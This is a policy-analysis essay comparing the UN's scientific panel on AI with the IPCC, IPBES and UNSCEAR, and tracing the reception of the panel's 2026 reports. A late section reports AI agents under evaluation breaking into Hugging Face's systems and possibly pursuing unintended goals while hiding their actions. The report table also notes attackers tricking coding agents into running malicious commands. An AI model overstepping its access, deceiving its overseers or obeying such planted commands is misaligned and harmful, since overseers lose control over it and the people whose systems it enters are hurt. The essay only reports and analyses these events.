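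Haas proposed that a panel is more independent when international organisations, rather than governments, select and fund its scientists, and when they recruit on merit and prefer active researchers to campaigners or science administrators. The AI panel does well on most of these measures, since the Secretary-General chose the candidates from an open call and most of the members are researchers. It does less well on funding, because governments and companies may both contribute money.

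Haas's evidence comes from a survey of treaty secretariats and from earlier studies. Efforts to protect the ozone layer and to reduce acid rain in Europe had well-organised science and good results. Efforts to clean up the Mediterranean had patchier monitoring and moderate results, while many programmes for other regional seas had no systematic scientific input and achieved little. This correlation doesn't show that the science produced the results, because governments that badly want to solve a problem may both pay for good science and act on it.

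Governments can also act without much science. In the 1980s, countries around the North Sea promised to cut emissions of many contaminants by 30 to 50%, though nobody knew enough about how the contaminants spread to predict what the cuts would achieve. The United Kingdom stopped dumping sewage sludge there even though evidence suggested that its share of the damage was marginal.

*Epistemic Institutions and Epistemic Cooperation in International Environmental Governance* challenges the general rule that scientific panels should be independent. It compares a treaty body that needs scientific advice with a company deciding whether to make a component or buy it. The treaty body can set up its own scientific committee or go to an independent one. On this view, independence has its own drawbacks, and the best choice may differ between treaties.

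Haas's position is also less strict than the numbered argument suggests. Haas wanted scientists to reach agreement in isolation, but then wanted "responsible carriers" to take their findings to politicians and the public to discuss the consequences. In a later chapter, Haas, Mitchell and Gonçalves (2022) wrote that most policy analysts want knowledge to be socially legitimate as well as accurate. Governments could therefore play a large part in receiving and debating a report without helping to write it.

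### Ozone, radiation and the AGGG

The early ozone assessments show that a panel can be influential without governments as members. Tolba's adviser Peter Usher described them to Agrawala as ad hoc, low-key and driven by science, though politically undemocratic. They nevertheless led to the Vienna Convention of 1985. Later, according to Haas, monitoring of the ozone layer led governments to ban CFCs, then to phase them out faster and to restrict further substances.

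Independence may not have been the reason for this success. Influential governments already wanted an ozone treaty, and Usher thought that nobody could have repeated the approach for climate change.

The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) resembles the AI panel more closely than the ozone assessments do. The General Assembly created UNSCEAR in 1955, and it reports directly to the Assembly. Pouget and colleagues write that governments supply data, request reports and review drafts, but do not approve the text. UNSCEAR's assessments have shaped radiation safety standards worldwide for nearly seventy years, according to *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University brief by Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025).

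UNSCEAR is strong evidence that governments will defer to a report they have not approved. But it has some advantages over the AI panel. Its 31 member states nominate its experts, which involves governments more than the AI panel does. It also covers a fairly stable science and leaves the economic benefits of nuclear technology to other bodies. Pouget and colleagues doubted that its light-touch approach would work as well for AI, which changes quickly and matters a great deal to national economies and security.

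The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG) was more independent of governments than the IPCC but had much less influence, which is a problem for the argument that independence gives a panel authority. Haas could correctly reply that nobody carried the group's findings to politicians, but this means that independence was not enough.

| Body | Governments' part in the reports | Who was ready to use them | Influence |
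|---|---|---|---|
| Early ozone assessments | Little; scientists led the work | Governments that already wanted a treaty | Strong |
| UNSCEAR | Nominate experts, supply data and review drafts | The International Atomic Energy Agency and other regulators | Strong |
| AGGG | None | Only the heads of its three sponsors | Weak |
| IPCC | Review drafts and approve summaries | Negotiators of the climate convention | Strong |

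In all three influential cases, people with the power to act were ready to use the findings. Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and some of these people may have become interested because of the reports. But this pattern fits the evidence better than a rule that governments should be more involved or less involved.

By this test, the AI panel's position is fairly weak, because no treaty negotiators or international regulator are waiting for its reports. The nearest equivalent is the consultation on common understandings at the Global Dialogue in May 2027, and the General Assembly did not require participants to use the panel's findings.

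### The AGGG's four faults

Agrawala blamed the failure of the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG) on its narrow audience, its undefined subject, and its lack of money and of any duty to report. When the General Assembly set up the AI panel, it avoided some of these faults better than others.

The AI panel's formal audience is every UN member state, but its practical audience may be much smaller because foreign ministries usually handle business at the UN while other ministries regulate AI. The IPCC deals with this problem through national focal points. According to Hughes and colleagues, these are offices that member governments name to connect the panel with their countries' ministries and experts. The AI panel's founding resolution does not ask governments to name focal points, but they could easily do so without gaining any power over the panel's text.

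Agrawala complained that the AGGG had no duty to report and did not have to seek direction from governments. The AI panel must report to the Global Dialogue every year, but it doesn't have to seek direction from governments either. On the participation argument, this is a serious remaining fault, while on the independence argument it is one of the panel's main strengths.

The AI panel's subject is defined but very broad. Pouget and colleagues saw advantages in breadth, since many countries care as much about missing the benefits of AI as about its risks. But a broad report gives governments more to disagree about and leaves less room for each topic. An official who wanted to know whether a particular safeguard works might find only one paragraph on it.

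Lack of money is the fault that the AI panel most clearly shares with the AGGG. The UN's regular budget pays for UNSCEAR, whereas the AI panel depends on existing UN resources and donations. Morse and colleagues noted during the negotiations that the experts would also have full-time jobs. Overcommitted members were a problem for the AGGG too. The AI panel's members met often before their first report, but it may be hard to keep that up for three years.

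Correcting all four faults would still not give the AI panel a coalition of governments, which climate policy lacked in 1985. Whether the panel can find one depends partly on how AI differs from climate change.

### Where the climate analogy breaks down

#### The speed of change

*How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* (Pouget, November 2024) called time the biggest challenge for any international assessment of AI. The IPCC launched nearly a decade after the first scientific meeting in Villach in 1980, and took two more years to publish a report. In 2024, some people in the AI industry expected human-level AI within three years. In March 2026, António Guterres told the UN AI panel's members that they were in "a race against time", according to *The world is looking to you for clarity* (Global Issues, 2026).

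This weakens the case for copying the IPCC's procedures. A report on AI that took governments five years to agree on would describe systems that hardly anyone still used. A yearly report by independent experts is more likely to be relevant to policymakers.

Speed also makes it harder to settle findings. Seven years after its founding, the IPCC stated that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. Climate scientists also have models for long-term projections, while AI researchers have no widely accepted method. Pouget noted that expert estimates of when AI will reach particular levels of performance can differ by decades or even centuries. The AI panel may therefore gain authority on what AI systems can do now well before it gains any on what they will do in ten years.

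Velasco and colleagues go further, arguing that scientists do not yet agree on what AI is or what effects it can have. This overstates the disagreement, since researchers can agree that a system writes working code without agreeing on how to define AI. But the argument is a fair reason not to expect one authoritative account of AI's effects on society.

#### Evidence that companies hold

Governments collect much of the evidence on climate change themselves, for example through weather services and counts of national emissions, but much of the evidence on AI belongs to companies. According to Pouget, industry produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and universities produced 15. The share of new AI PhDs who stayed in academia fell from 42% in 2011 to under 20% in 2022, while more than 70% went to industry. Pouget also cites a review that found the main developers published almost nothing about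 the effects of their systems.

This weakens the participation argument. Governments that join a climate panel bring data as well as political support, but those on an AI panel might have little data to bring unless they could require companies to disclose what they know. Hughes and colleagues also thought that those who hold the relevant knowledge should help design a panel. For AI, that would mean giving companies a role, but most governments wanted the panel to be independent of companies.

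Pouget and colleagues suggested using trusted intermediaries. A company would give its test results to a body such as a government AI safety institute, which would remove commercial secrets and pass the rest on to the panel. The panel would learn more, but it would have to trust the intermediary's choice of what to leave out.

Governments could also collect the evidence. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes an arrangement in which national governments gather and analyse most of the data on risks and report it to the UN. The World Health Organization already monitors epidemic risks this way. The arrangement would give governments a part in the panel's work without letting them edit its reports. But many governments lack the staff to do this, and those with the most to report may want to keep their data secret.

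#### Two leading countries

Companies in the United States and China make most of the leading AI systems. If those two governments ignored the AI panel, it could have authority with every other government and still have little effect on how companies build the most capable systems.

Climate change also involved a few very large emitters. But the United States helped design the IPCC, while it voted against appointing the AI panel's members. It objected to the UN's role in AI, so neither more government participation in the panel nor more independence from governments would have satisfied it. This difference therefore weakens the analogy more than the others do.

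The panel could still matter a great deal to other countries. Governments that import AI systems decide whether schools, hospitals and police forces may use them, and few can test the systems properly. According to Digital Watch's *UN warns of urgency in shaping responsible AI governance*, Guterres has argued that even the leading countries and companies cannot see the full picture alone. That gives them a reason to read the panel's reports, though not necessarily to defer to the panel.

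*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, test ways of building consensus based on lessons from the IPCC. The paper gives the lack of compelling alternatives as one reason, although the General Assembly had founded the AI panel about two months earlier. A research conference might more easily win the trust of scientists at American companies, but it would have even fewer links to governments than the AI panel has.

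#### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, another expert report on AI, already existed when the General Assembly founded the panel. The British government commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN panel, led the work. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed from January 2025.

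According to Pouget and colleagues, the interim version covered only the risks of advanced, general-purpose AI. It left out the benefits of AI, as well as systems such as facial recognition. It used published sources and had no way to include companies' private data. The UN panel covers far more subjects and answers to many more countries, but it had the same difficulty with private data.

Governments had more access to the writing of the interim report than they have in the UN panel. Representatives of 30 countries, the European Union and the UN could comment on the text during drafting and record disagreement. The Irish representative objected that the tone was "excessively negative". Bengio had full editorial control, so governments had no veto. The UN panel could offer a similar arrangement to all member states.

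The IPCC also started in a field with other assessments. The AGGG workshops' expert recommendations finally appeared in four volumes in 1990, but Agrawala found that the IPCC's first assessment, an intergovernmental report, eclipsed them. In AI, both reports come from experts, so the UN panel cannot rely on government membership to set it apart.

If the two reports agree, each may make the other more convincing. But a sceptical government might not treat them as independent evidence, because Bengio leads one and co-chairs the panel behind the other. If they disagree, governments can choose the one they prefer. Oweke argues that no other institution has the AI panel's combination of scope, representation and standing. That is probably right for AI as a whole, but the panel has a well-established rival on the risks of the most advanced systems.

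### What the advisers recommended

Pouget and colleagues wanted two separate reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments closely involved, while independent scientists elsewhere would write a narrower, more technical one each year on the risks of advanced AI. They considered three hosts for the second report:

- The OECD had the strongest record of producing yearly technical reports but was a club of mostly rich countries.
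- The network of national AI safety institutes had close links to the technology but few members.
- The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, was more inclusive but had less reliable funding.

They warned that a UN report led purely by scientists might say less about AI's risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. The General Assembly created a panel very close to this model. The warning is serious, but they acknowledged that involving every government also had problems. Panels founded after the IPCC had not matched its influence, and governments were finding it harder to agree in intergovernmental bodies generally. They also accepted that if the world could have only one report, a scientific one led by the UN would probably be the most workable.

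Pouget and colleagues' advice on coordination is still useful. They suggested that the UN panel and the team behind the Safety Report could observe each other's meetings, share advisers and agree on who will cover what. They also cautioned against tying the reports together so closely that a political dispute over one would delay the other.

Morse and colleagues modelled their elected council of states partly on the UN's civil aviation agency, whose council of 36 states appoints a technical commission, and on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board of 35 approves safety standards. Governments use both agencies' rules every day, so they have a strong reason to take part. They might have been less interested in a council that mainly approved experts and reports. Morse and colleagues warned that leaving out the leading AI countries would badly damage the panel's credibility.

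They also suggested separate advisory councils for industry and civil society, a proposal that does not depend on governments. Each council would meet at least three times a year and comment on drafts. The AI panel could hold such consultations informally under its present terms. It would have to publish the comments, or readers would wonder what companies had asked it to change.

Oweke sees the panel's task as balancing legitimacy with governments against scientific credibility. For legitimacy, Oweke recommends open decisions about procedure, visible independence and reports that reflect diverse perspectives. Credibility would require rigorous ways of selecting evidence and reviewing drafts, and findings that keep up with the technology. The advice is sensible, and the members could follow most of it without anyone's permission. But treating the task as a single balance makes the choice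 look harder than it is, because a panel can be close to governments at some stages and independent at others. Governments request reports from UNSCEAR and comment on drafts, for example, but its experts keep control of the text.

Velasco and colleagues also want the panel to remain independent. They recommend that it draw on social science, local knowledge and companies' expertise while guarding against conflicts of interest. They think the panel needs to report faster than older panels have and to use new methods for handling very large amounts of evidence. Their main lesson from UNSCEAR is that scientists are more credible when somebody else makes the rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency turns UNSCEAR's findings on radiation into safety standards. No international body does this for AI, so each government has to decide what to do with the panel's findings, and governments with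 the fewest experts will need the most help.

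## What each panel's first reports led to

No regulator or treaty body is waiting to use the AI panel's findings, so its early influence depends on what governments choose to do with them. The first reports of the IPCC and IPBES both led to formal decisions. The three panels can be roughly compared by how long each took to report after governments decided to create it, what governments formally did with the report, and who disputed it.

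### The IPCC's first assessment, 1990

The IPCC finished its first assessment in August 1990, two years and two months after WMO's Executive Council agreed to create the panel. Its scientists were certain that human emissions were adding to the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and would warm the planet. They expected warming of about 0.3°C per decade over the next century if emissions were not limited. They could not yet show that people had caused the warming already observed, and thought clear proof was unlikely for at least a decade.

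In November 1990, ministers at a world climate conference in Geneva called for treaty talks, and on 21 December the General Assembly created the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee to hold them. Negotiators agreed on the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, and more than 150 states signed it in Rio de Janeiro that June.

The UN General Assembly had begun working towards a climate treaty before the IPCC had written anything. In December 1988 it asked for advice on what a possible convention should contain. A year later, eight months before the IPCC finished its first assessment, the Assembly backed preparations for negotiations and recommended starting them soon after the panel reported. The assessment probably affected the timing of the talks more than the decision to hold them.

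The science also influenced governments less than the speed of their response suggests. The IPCC's scientists had calculated that holding carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration would require an immediate cut in emissions of more than 60%. In the convention, developed countries accepted only a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the decade.

Few governments openly disputed the findings. The United States opposed binding limits, mainly citing cost and remaining uncertainty. Brazil and Mexico objected to the process because so few developing countries had taken part. Lobbyists for the US fossil-fuel industry made most of the attacks on the panel's credibility.

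### The IPBES pollinator assessment, 2016

IPBES finished its first thematic assessment, on pollinators and food production, three years and ten months after its founding. Governments commissioned the assessment only in December 2013, after agreeing on procedures, and approved its summary in Kuala Lumpur in February 2016. The work itself therefore took about as long as the IPCC's first assessment.

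The experts found that more than three-quarters of the leading types of food crop depend at least partly on animal pollination. They estimated that about 16% of the world's vertebrate pollinators, such as birds and bats, were at risk of extinction. They also described how pesticides, farming practices and habitat loss threatened wild bees.

The Convention on Biological Diversity was an obvious user of IPBES's work, and its scientific advisers took up the assessment within two months. The convention's members met in Cancún, Mexico, that December. They welcomed the findings, encouraged countries to protect habitats and reduce the use of harmful pesticides, and asked for a new plan of action on pollinators, which they adopted in 2018. A group of mostly European governments, led by the Netherlands, also formed a coalition to protect pollinators.

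As with climate, some of this would probably have happened anyway. The convention had run a pollinator initiative since 2000, and in 2013 the European Union had restricted three pesticides to protect bees. The assessment gave these efforts a shared body of evidence, but it is hard to name a policy that exists only because of it.

The main dispute was about the authors. In a December 2014 letter to *Nature*, three scientists objected that the team included employees of the pesticide makers Bayer and Syngenta. Critics of the AI panel later raised similar concerns about its members from technology companies.

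### The AI panel's preliminary report, 2026

The AI panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, ten months after the General Assembly founded it and less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. The members organised their findings under seven themes. The table gives one example from the report for each theme.

| Theme | Example |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | In 16 months, top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% |
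| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease; it prevented blindness where patients could get follow-up care |
| Economic implications | Employment fell by about 15%, in relative terms, among young US workers in exposed occupations, but Danish data show almost no effect |
| Security, systems and the environment | Attackers tricked AI coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
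| Human rights, information and democracy | In studies of AI persuasion, false claims were as persuasive as true ones |
| Culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Researchers link chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs to severe mental health incidents, including deaths |
| Management, governance and reliability | The companies that build the leading systems largely design the safety tests for them |

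The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded more broadly that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it, that a few companies and countries control its development, and that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15%. The panel also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act.

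The report's stated standard was the "best available evidence" at the time of publication, with broad consensus among the members. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio told the General Assembly during questions on 19 June that each member could read the finished text and refuse to sign off on it, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic record of the session. If a member had refused, the panel would have recorded the disagreement at the end of the report. Nobody refused, and no single member could have blocked publication.

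Bengio also said that the panel sometimes kept to points on which "a sufficient majority" agreed. That could be a lower bar than broad consensus, and the co-chairs did not say how large the majority had to be. The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, stressed the opposite risk. According to UN Transcripts, she called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" at the launch, because 40 scientists who have to agree tend to move towards the centre. Critics of the IPCC's summaries make a similar complaint. Keeping governments out of the drafting removes political bargaining, but a large group of experts can still weaken a finding to reach agreement.

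The AI panel listed several subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on economic growth and jobs, and how far AI helps terrorists develop biological weapons. But it did not consistently grade its confidence in individual findings. In 1990, the IPCC's scientists had separated what they were certain of from what they could calculate with confidence and what they predicted.

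Speed also limited the report. Ressa said that the members wrote it in about a month and a half and that its figures, which ran to May, already felt old in July.

### What governments wanted from it

At the June session, governments had not yet seen the report, so their statements show what they hoped to get from the panel.

Many developing countries wanted recommendations from the AI panel. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations" and how the panel's work would feed into UN negotiations. China hoped for practical recommendations on AI development and warned against an "AI Iron Curtain". Brazil also expected recommendations. At Busan, Brazil and China had tried to stop IPBES from prescribing policy. They may have changed their position because a biodiversity panel might have told them to limit farming or logging,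 whereas an AI panel might tell rich countries to share technology and pay for training.

India belongs to the same bloc but asked the panel to avoid prescribing policy and to give equal attention to AI's benefits. Bengio replied to India, Uruguay and the European Union that the panel makes no recommendations because making them would quickly politicise it.

The European Union asked mainly about procedure: how the panel managed conflicts of interest, how the report would show disagreements, and whether the panel could respond quickly to events between annual reports. The United Kingdom asked whether the panel would publish its methods and how it would avoid duplicating the *International AI Safety Report*. Ressa answered that the panel had relied on the Safety Report's synthesis of risks and cited it. This saved time, but it gives sceptics another reason not to count the two reports as independent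 evidence.

Russia wanted the report to be politically neutral and to cover only non-military AI. It also asked how people could oversee AI systems that help build their own successors. South Korea asked to see the text before the Global Dialogue. The United States did not speak.

### The reception in Geneva

The co-chairs presented the report in a session of about an hour on 6 July, the first morning of the Dialogue, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that delegations from 163 countries attended over the two days, but the EU's diplomatic service counted more than 170.

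The European Union (EU) gave the panel its clearest official endorsement. In its statement *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU said that the preliminary findings had "already made an important contribution to this Dialogue". It complained that political debate about AI was moving faster than the evidence, and expected the panel to provide a factual baseline. It did not say which findings had changed its own policy.

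More than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE, but the United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises her remarks as emphasising adoption, economic growth and liberty, and mentions no objection to the panel's findings. SpaceDaily reported that in February the head of the US delegation to a summit in New Delhi had said the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The United States has therefore disputed the UN's right to do this work much more clearly than it has disputed the panel's findings.

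China's public response was friendly but general. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, covered the findings without criticism, and a commentary from Fudan University praised the experts for reaching so much agreement so quickly. Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The new organization could support the UN panel's work, but it could also draw governments' attention away from the UN.

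The G77 was more concerned with whether the report would help than with whether it was right. Tanner and colleagues note that in the consultations before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The panel addressed both priorities by arguing that access to AI is not enough if a country cannot test, adapt or influence the systems it uses.

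A similar idea appears in the official summary by the Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. According to the abstract in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw agreement that countries need to build "capacity, not access alone". The abstract does not mention the panel. The panel may have influenced the summary, but developing countries had been asking for more capacity long before July, so both may reflect the same demand. The wording could matter because governments are to take the summary into account when they consult on common understandings in 2027.

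Participants at a later discussion organised by Tanner and colleagues were cautiously positive. Some thought the report had helped the UN to talk about safety and security as well as capacity-building. Others found the Dialogue abstract and saw no clear path from it to action.

### Critics outside government

The most detailed criticism came from the researchers Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, who complained that the panel warned against relying on companies' own safety tests but then relied heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. Their example was the estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. The example is weaker than it looks, because METR, which publishes the measurements, tests AI systems but does not build them. The broader complaint is fair, because the panel did not explain how it allowed for the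 interests of those who produced its evidence.

Tucker and colleagues also thought the report gave too much space to the most advanced systems and catastrophic risks, and too little to the harms of systems already in use. In their view, this emphasis resembled the research interests of some prominent members. Unless the panel explains how it chose its priorities, readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or those members' interests.

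They raised a similar question about funding. The report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors but doesn't give the amounts or conditions of their donations.

Other critics wanted the panel to blame people and companies more directly. Eryk Salvaggio titled an essay *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. The Manushya Foundation, a campaign group, wanted the panel's central finding to be about the ownership and business model of large technology companies. Journalists at the launch pressed for policy recommendations. One asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to check new models before release, and Bengio repeated that recommendations were not the panel's role.

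Most of these objections are about emphasis, independence or the lack of recommendations. They do not show that a major finding is false, though critics had only a few weeks to check a report covering seven subjects.

### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was a better test of the panel's speed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel published the brief, which assessed the incident, on 21 September, as world leaders gathered at the General Assembly. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), describes the brief as an advance unedited version.

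The subject was not among the panel's announced briefs, which included the environment, child safety and governance instruments. The members could respond to an event without waiting for governments to add it to a work programme. The European Union had asked for this kind of quick response in June and suggested cybersecurity as a subject.

The panel considered two explanations for the break-in. The simpler one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, so the agents could reach systems that should have been closed to them. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Both could be true, because poor security would explain how the agents got in but not why they tried to.

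According to Bengio, researchers had long warned of three conditions that could together lead to loss of control, and this incident had all three. The agents had a goal that people had not intended, they were capable enough to pursue it, and their environment did not stop them. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It found that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not consider the uncertainty reassuring.

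The panel compared possible safeguards with practices in aviation and medicine, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security. These points are closer to policy than most of the July report, but they leave the choice of measures to governments.

The resolution requires the panel to present its annual report at the Global Dialogue but sets no occasion for governments to respond to a brief. Governments can therefore ignore a brief more easily than the annual report, even one on an urgent subject.

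### The same brief with line-by-line approval

Suppose that governments had to agree on every sentence of the brief before the panel could publish it. A very fast timetable might look like this:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| The panel gathers evidence and writes a draft | 4 weeks |
| Experts and governments review it at the same time | 2 weeks |
| The panel revises the draft and translators prepare it in the six UN languages | 2 weeks |
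| Governments study the final version | 1 week |
| Delegates approve it line by line | 1 week |

These invented figures add up to ten weeks, slightly more than the panel took. The total would be longer if the reviewers didn't work through August, the translators finished late or a government blocked a sentence. Publication within two months would have been very unlikely.

Actual IPCC procedures are much slower. In June 2026, experts and governments were reviewing the second draft of a report on cities, with the approval session still about nine months away (IPCC, 2026). If the AI panel had sent out a draft in mid-August and followed that pace, governments would have approved it around May 2027, probably after the second Global Dialogue. A short brief should take less time than a full report, but even the IPCC's short technical papers took about six months.

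Governments also have to agree on the timetable. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported in late 2025 that IPCC members were deadlocked over the dates of their next main reports, partly because some wanted longer to review drafts. The dates were still undecided in June 2026, the IPCC (2026) told climate negotiators. Rushing a review of an AI report would be hardest on countries with few AI experts, which are also the most likely to value taking part.

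Delegates would probably have accepted text saying that agents had entered Hugging Face's systems and that basic security had failed. The finding about training methods would have been harder to accept, because it applies to much of the AI industry. The United States might have asked for evidence that the problem went beyond one company's evaluation. Russia, which wanted the panel to stay out of military matters, might have objected to the phrase "collective security", which has a particular meaning at the UN. Any of these objections could have improved a careless sentence, but they could also have left only the cybersecurity explanation in the text.

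Governments' agreement would have been valuable mainly for political reasons. It would have added little to the evidence unless they had information the panel lacked. If the United States and China had both accepted that AI agents can pursue goals nobody gave them, their diplomats would have found it awkward to deny this at the next Dialogue. The panel cannot secure that commitment just by publishing its findings.

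But the commitment would be most valuable if the United States, which voted against appointing the panel, took part. It could have taken part and blocked the brief, or stayed away and rejected the result. Alternatively, the panel could publish a brief at once and ask governments to approve a short statement on it later. Governments would then get the evidence while it was still current and have more time to decide how much of it they accepted.

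### Why early uptake is weak evidence

On the three measures, the AI panel is far ahead on speed and far behind on formal results.

| | IPCC | IPBES | AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | First assessment, August 1990 | Pollinators, February 2016 | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
| Time from founding decision | 2 years 2 months | 3 years 10 months | 10 months |
| What governments formally did | Opened treaty talks within four months; agreed on a convention in 1992 | Adopted a decision under the biodiversity convention within ten months | Heard the report at the Global Dialogue; the EU welcomed its findings |
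| Who disputed it | Mainly fossil-fuel lobbyists; Brazil and Mexico objected to the process | Scientists, over authors from pesticide companies | Researchers and campaigners, over independence and emphasis; the United States rejects the UN's role |

The difference in formal results is weak evidence of how the three panels work, because governments already wanted to act on climate and biodiversity. Supporters of a climate treaty had prepared the talks before the IPCC published its first report. The biodiversity convention had regular meetings at which its members could adopt a decision on pollinators. Even if the AI panel's report had been as persuasive as those of the other two panels, governments would have had no AI treaty under which to act on it.

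In 1990 the IPCC delivered a full assessment with summaries that governments had approved. The AI panel has delivered a preliminary report, and the United Nations says its first comprehensive one is due in 2027. Governments may reasonably wait for it. The next annual report is meant to inform the Dialogue in May 2027, so the panel again has less than a year to write it.

Governments have not openly opposed the AI panel's findings, which may mean that they accept them or that they see no need to fight over a report that does not yet affect their interests. The fossil-fuel lobby paid closer attention to the IPCC once the panel's work began to feed into treaty negotiations. If governments start to argue over the AI panel's wording in 2027, its reports may have begun to affect their interests.
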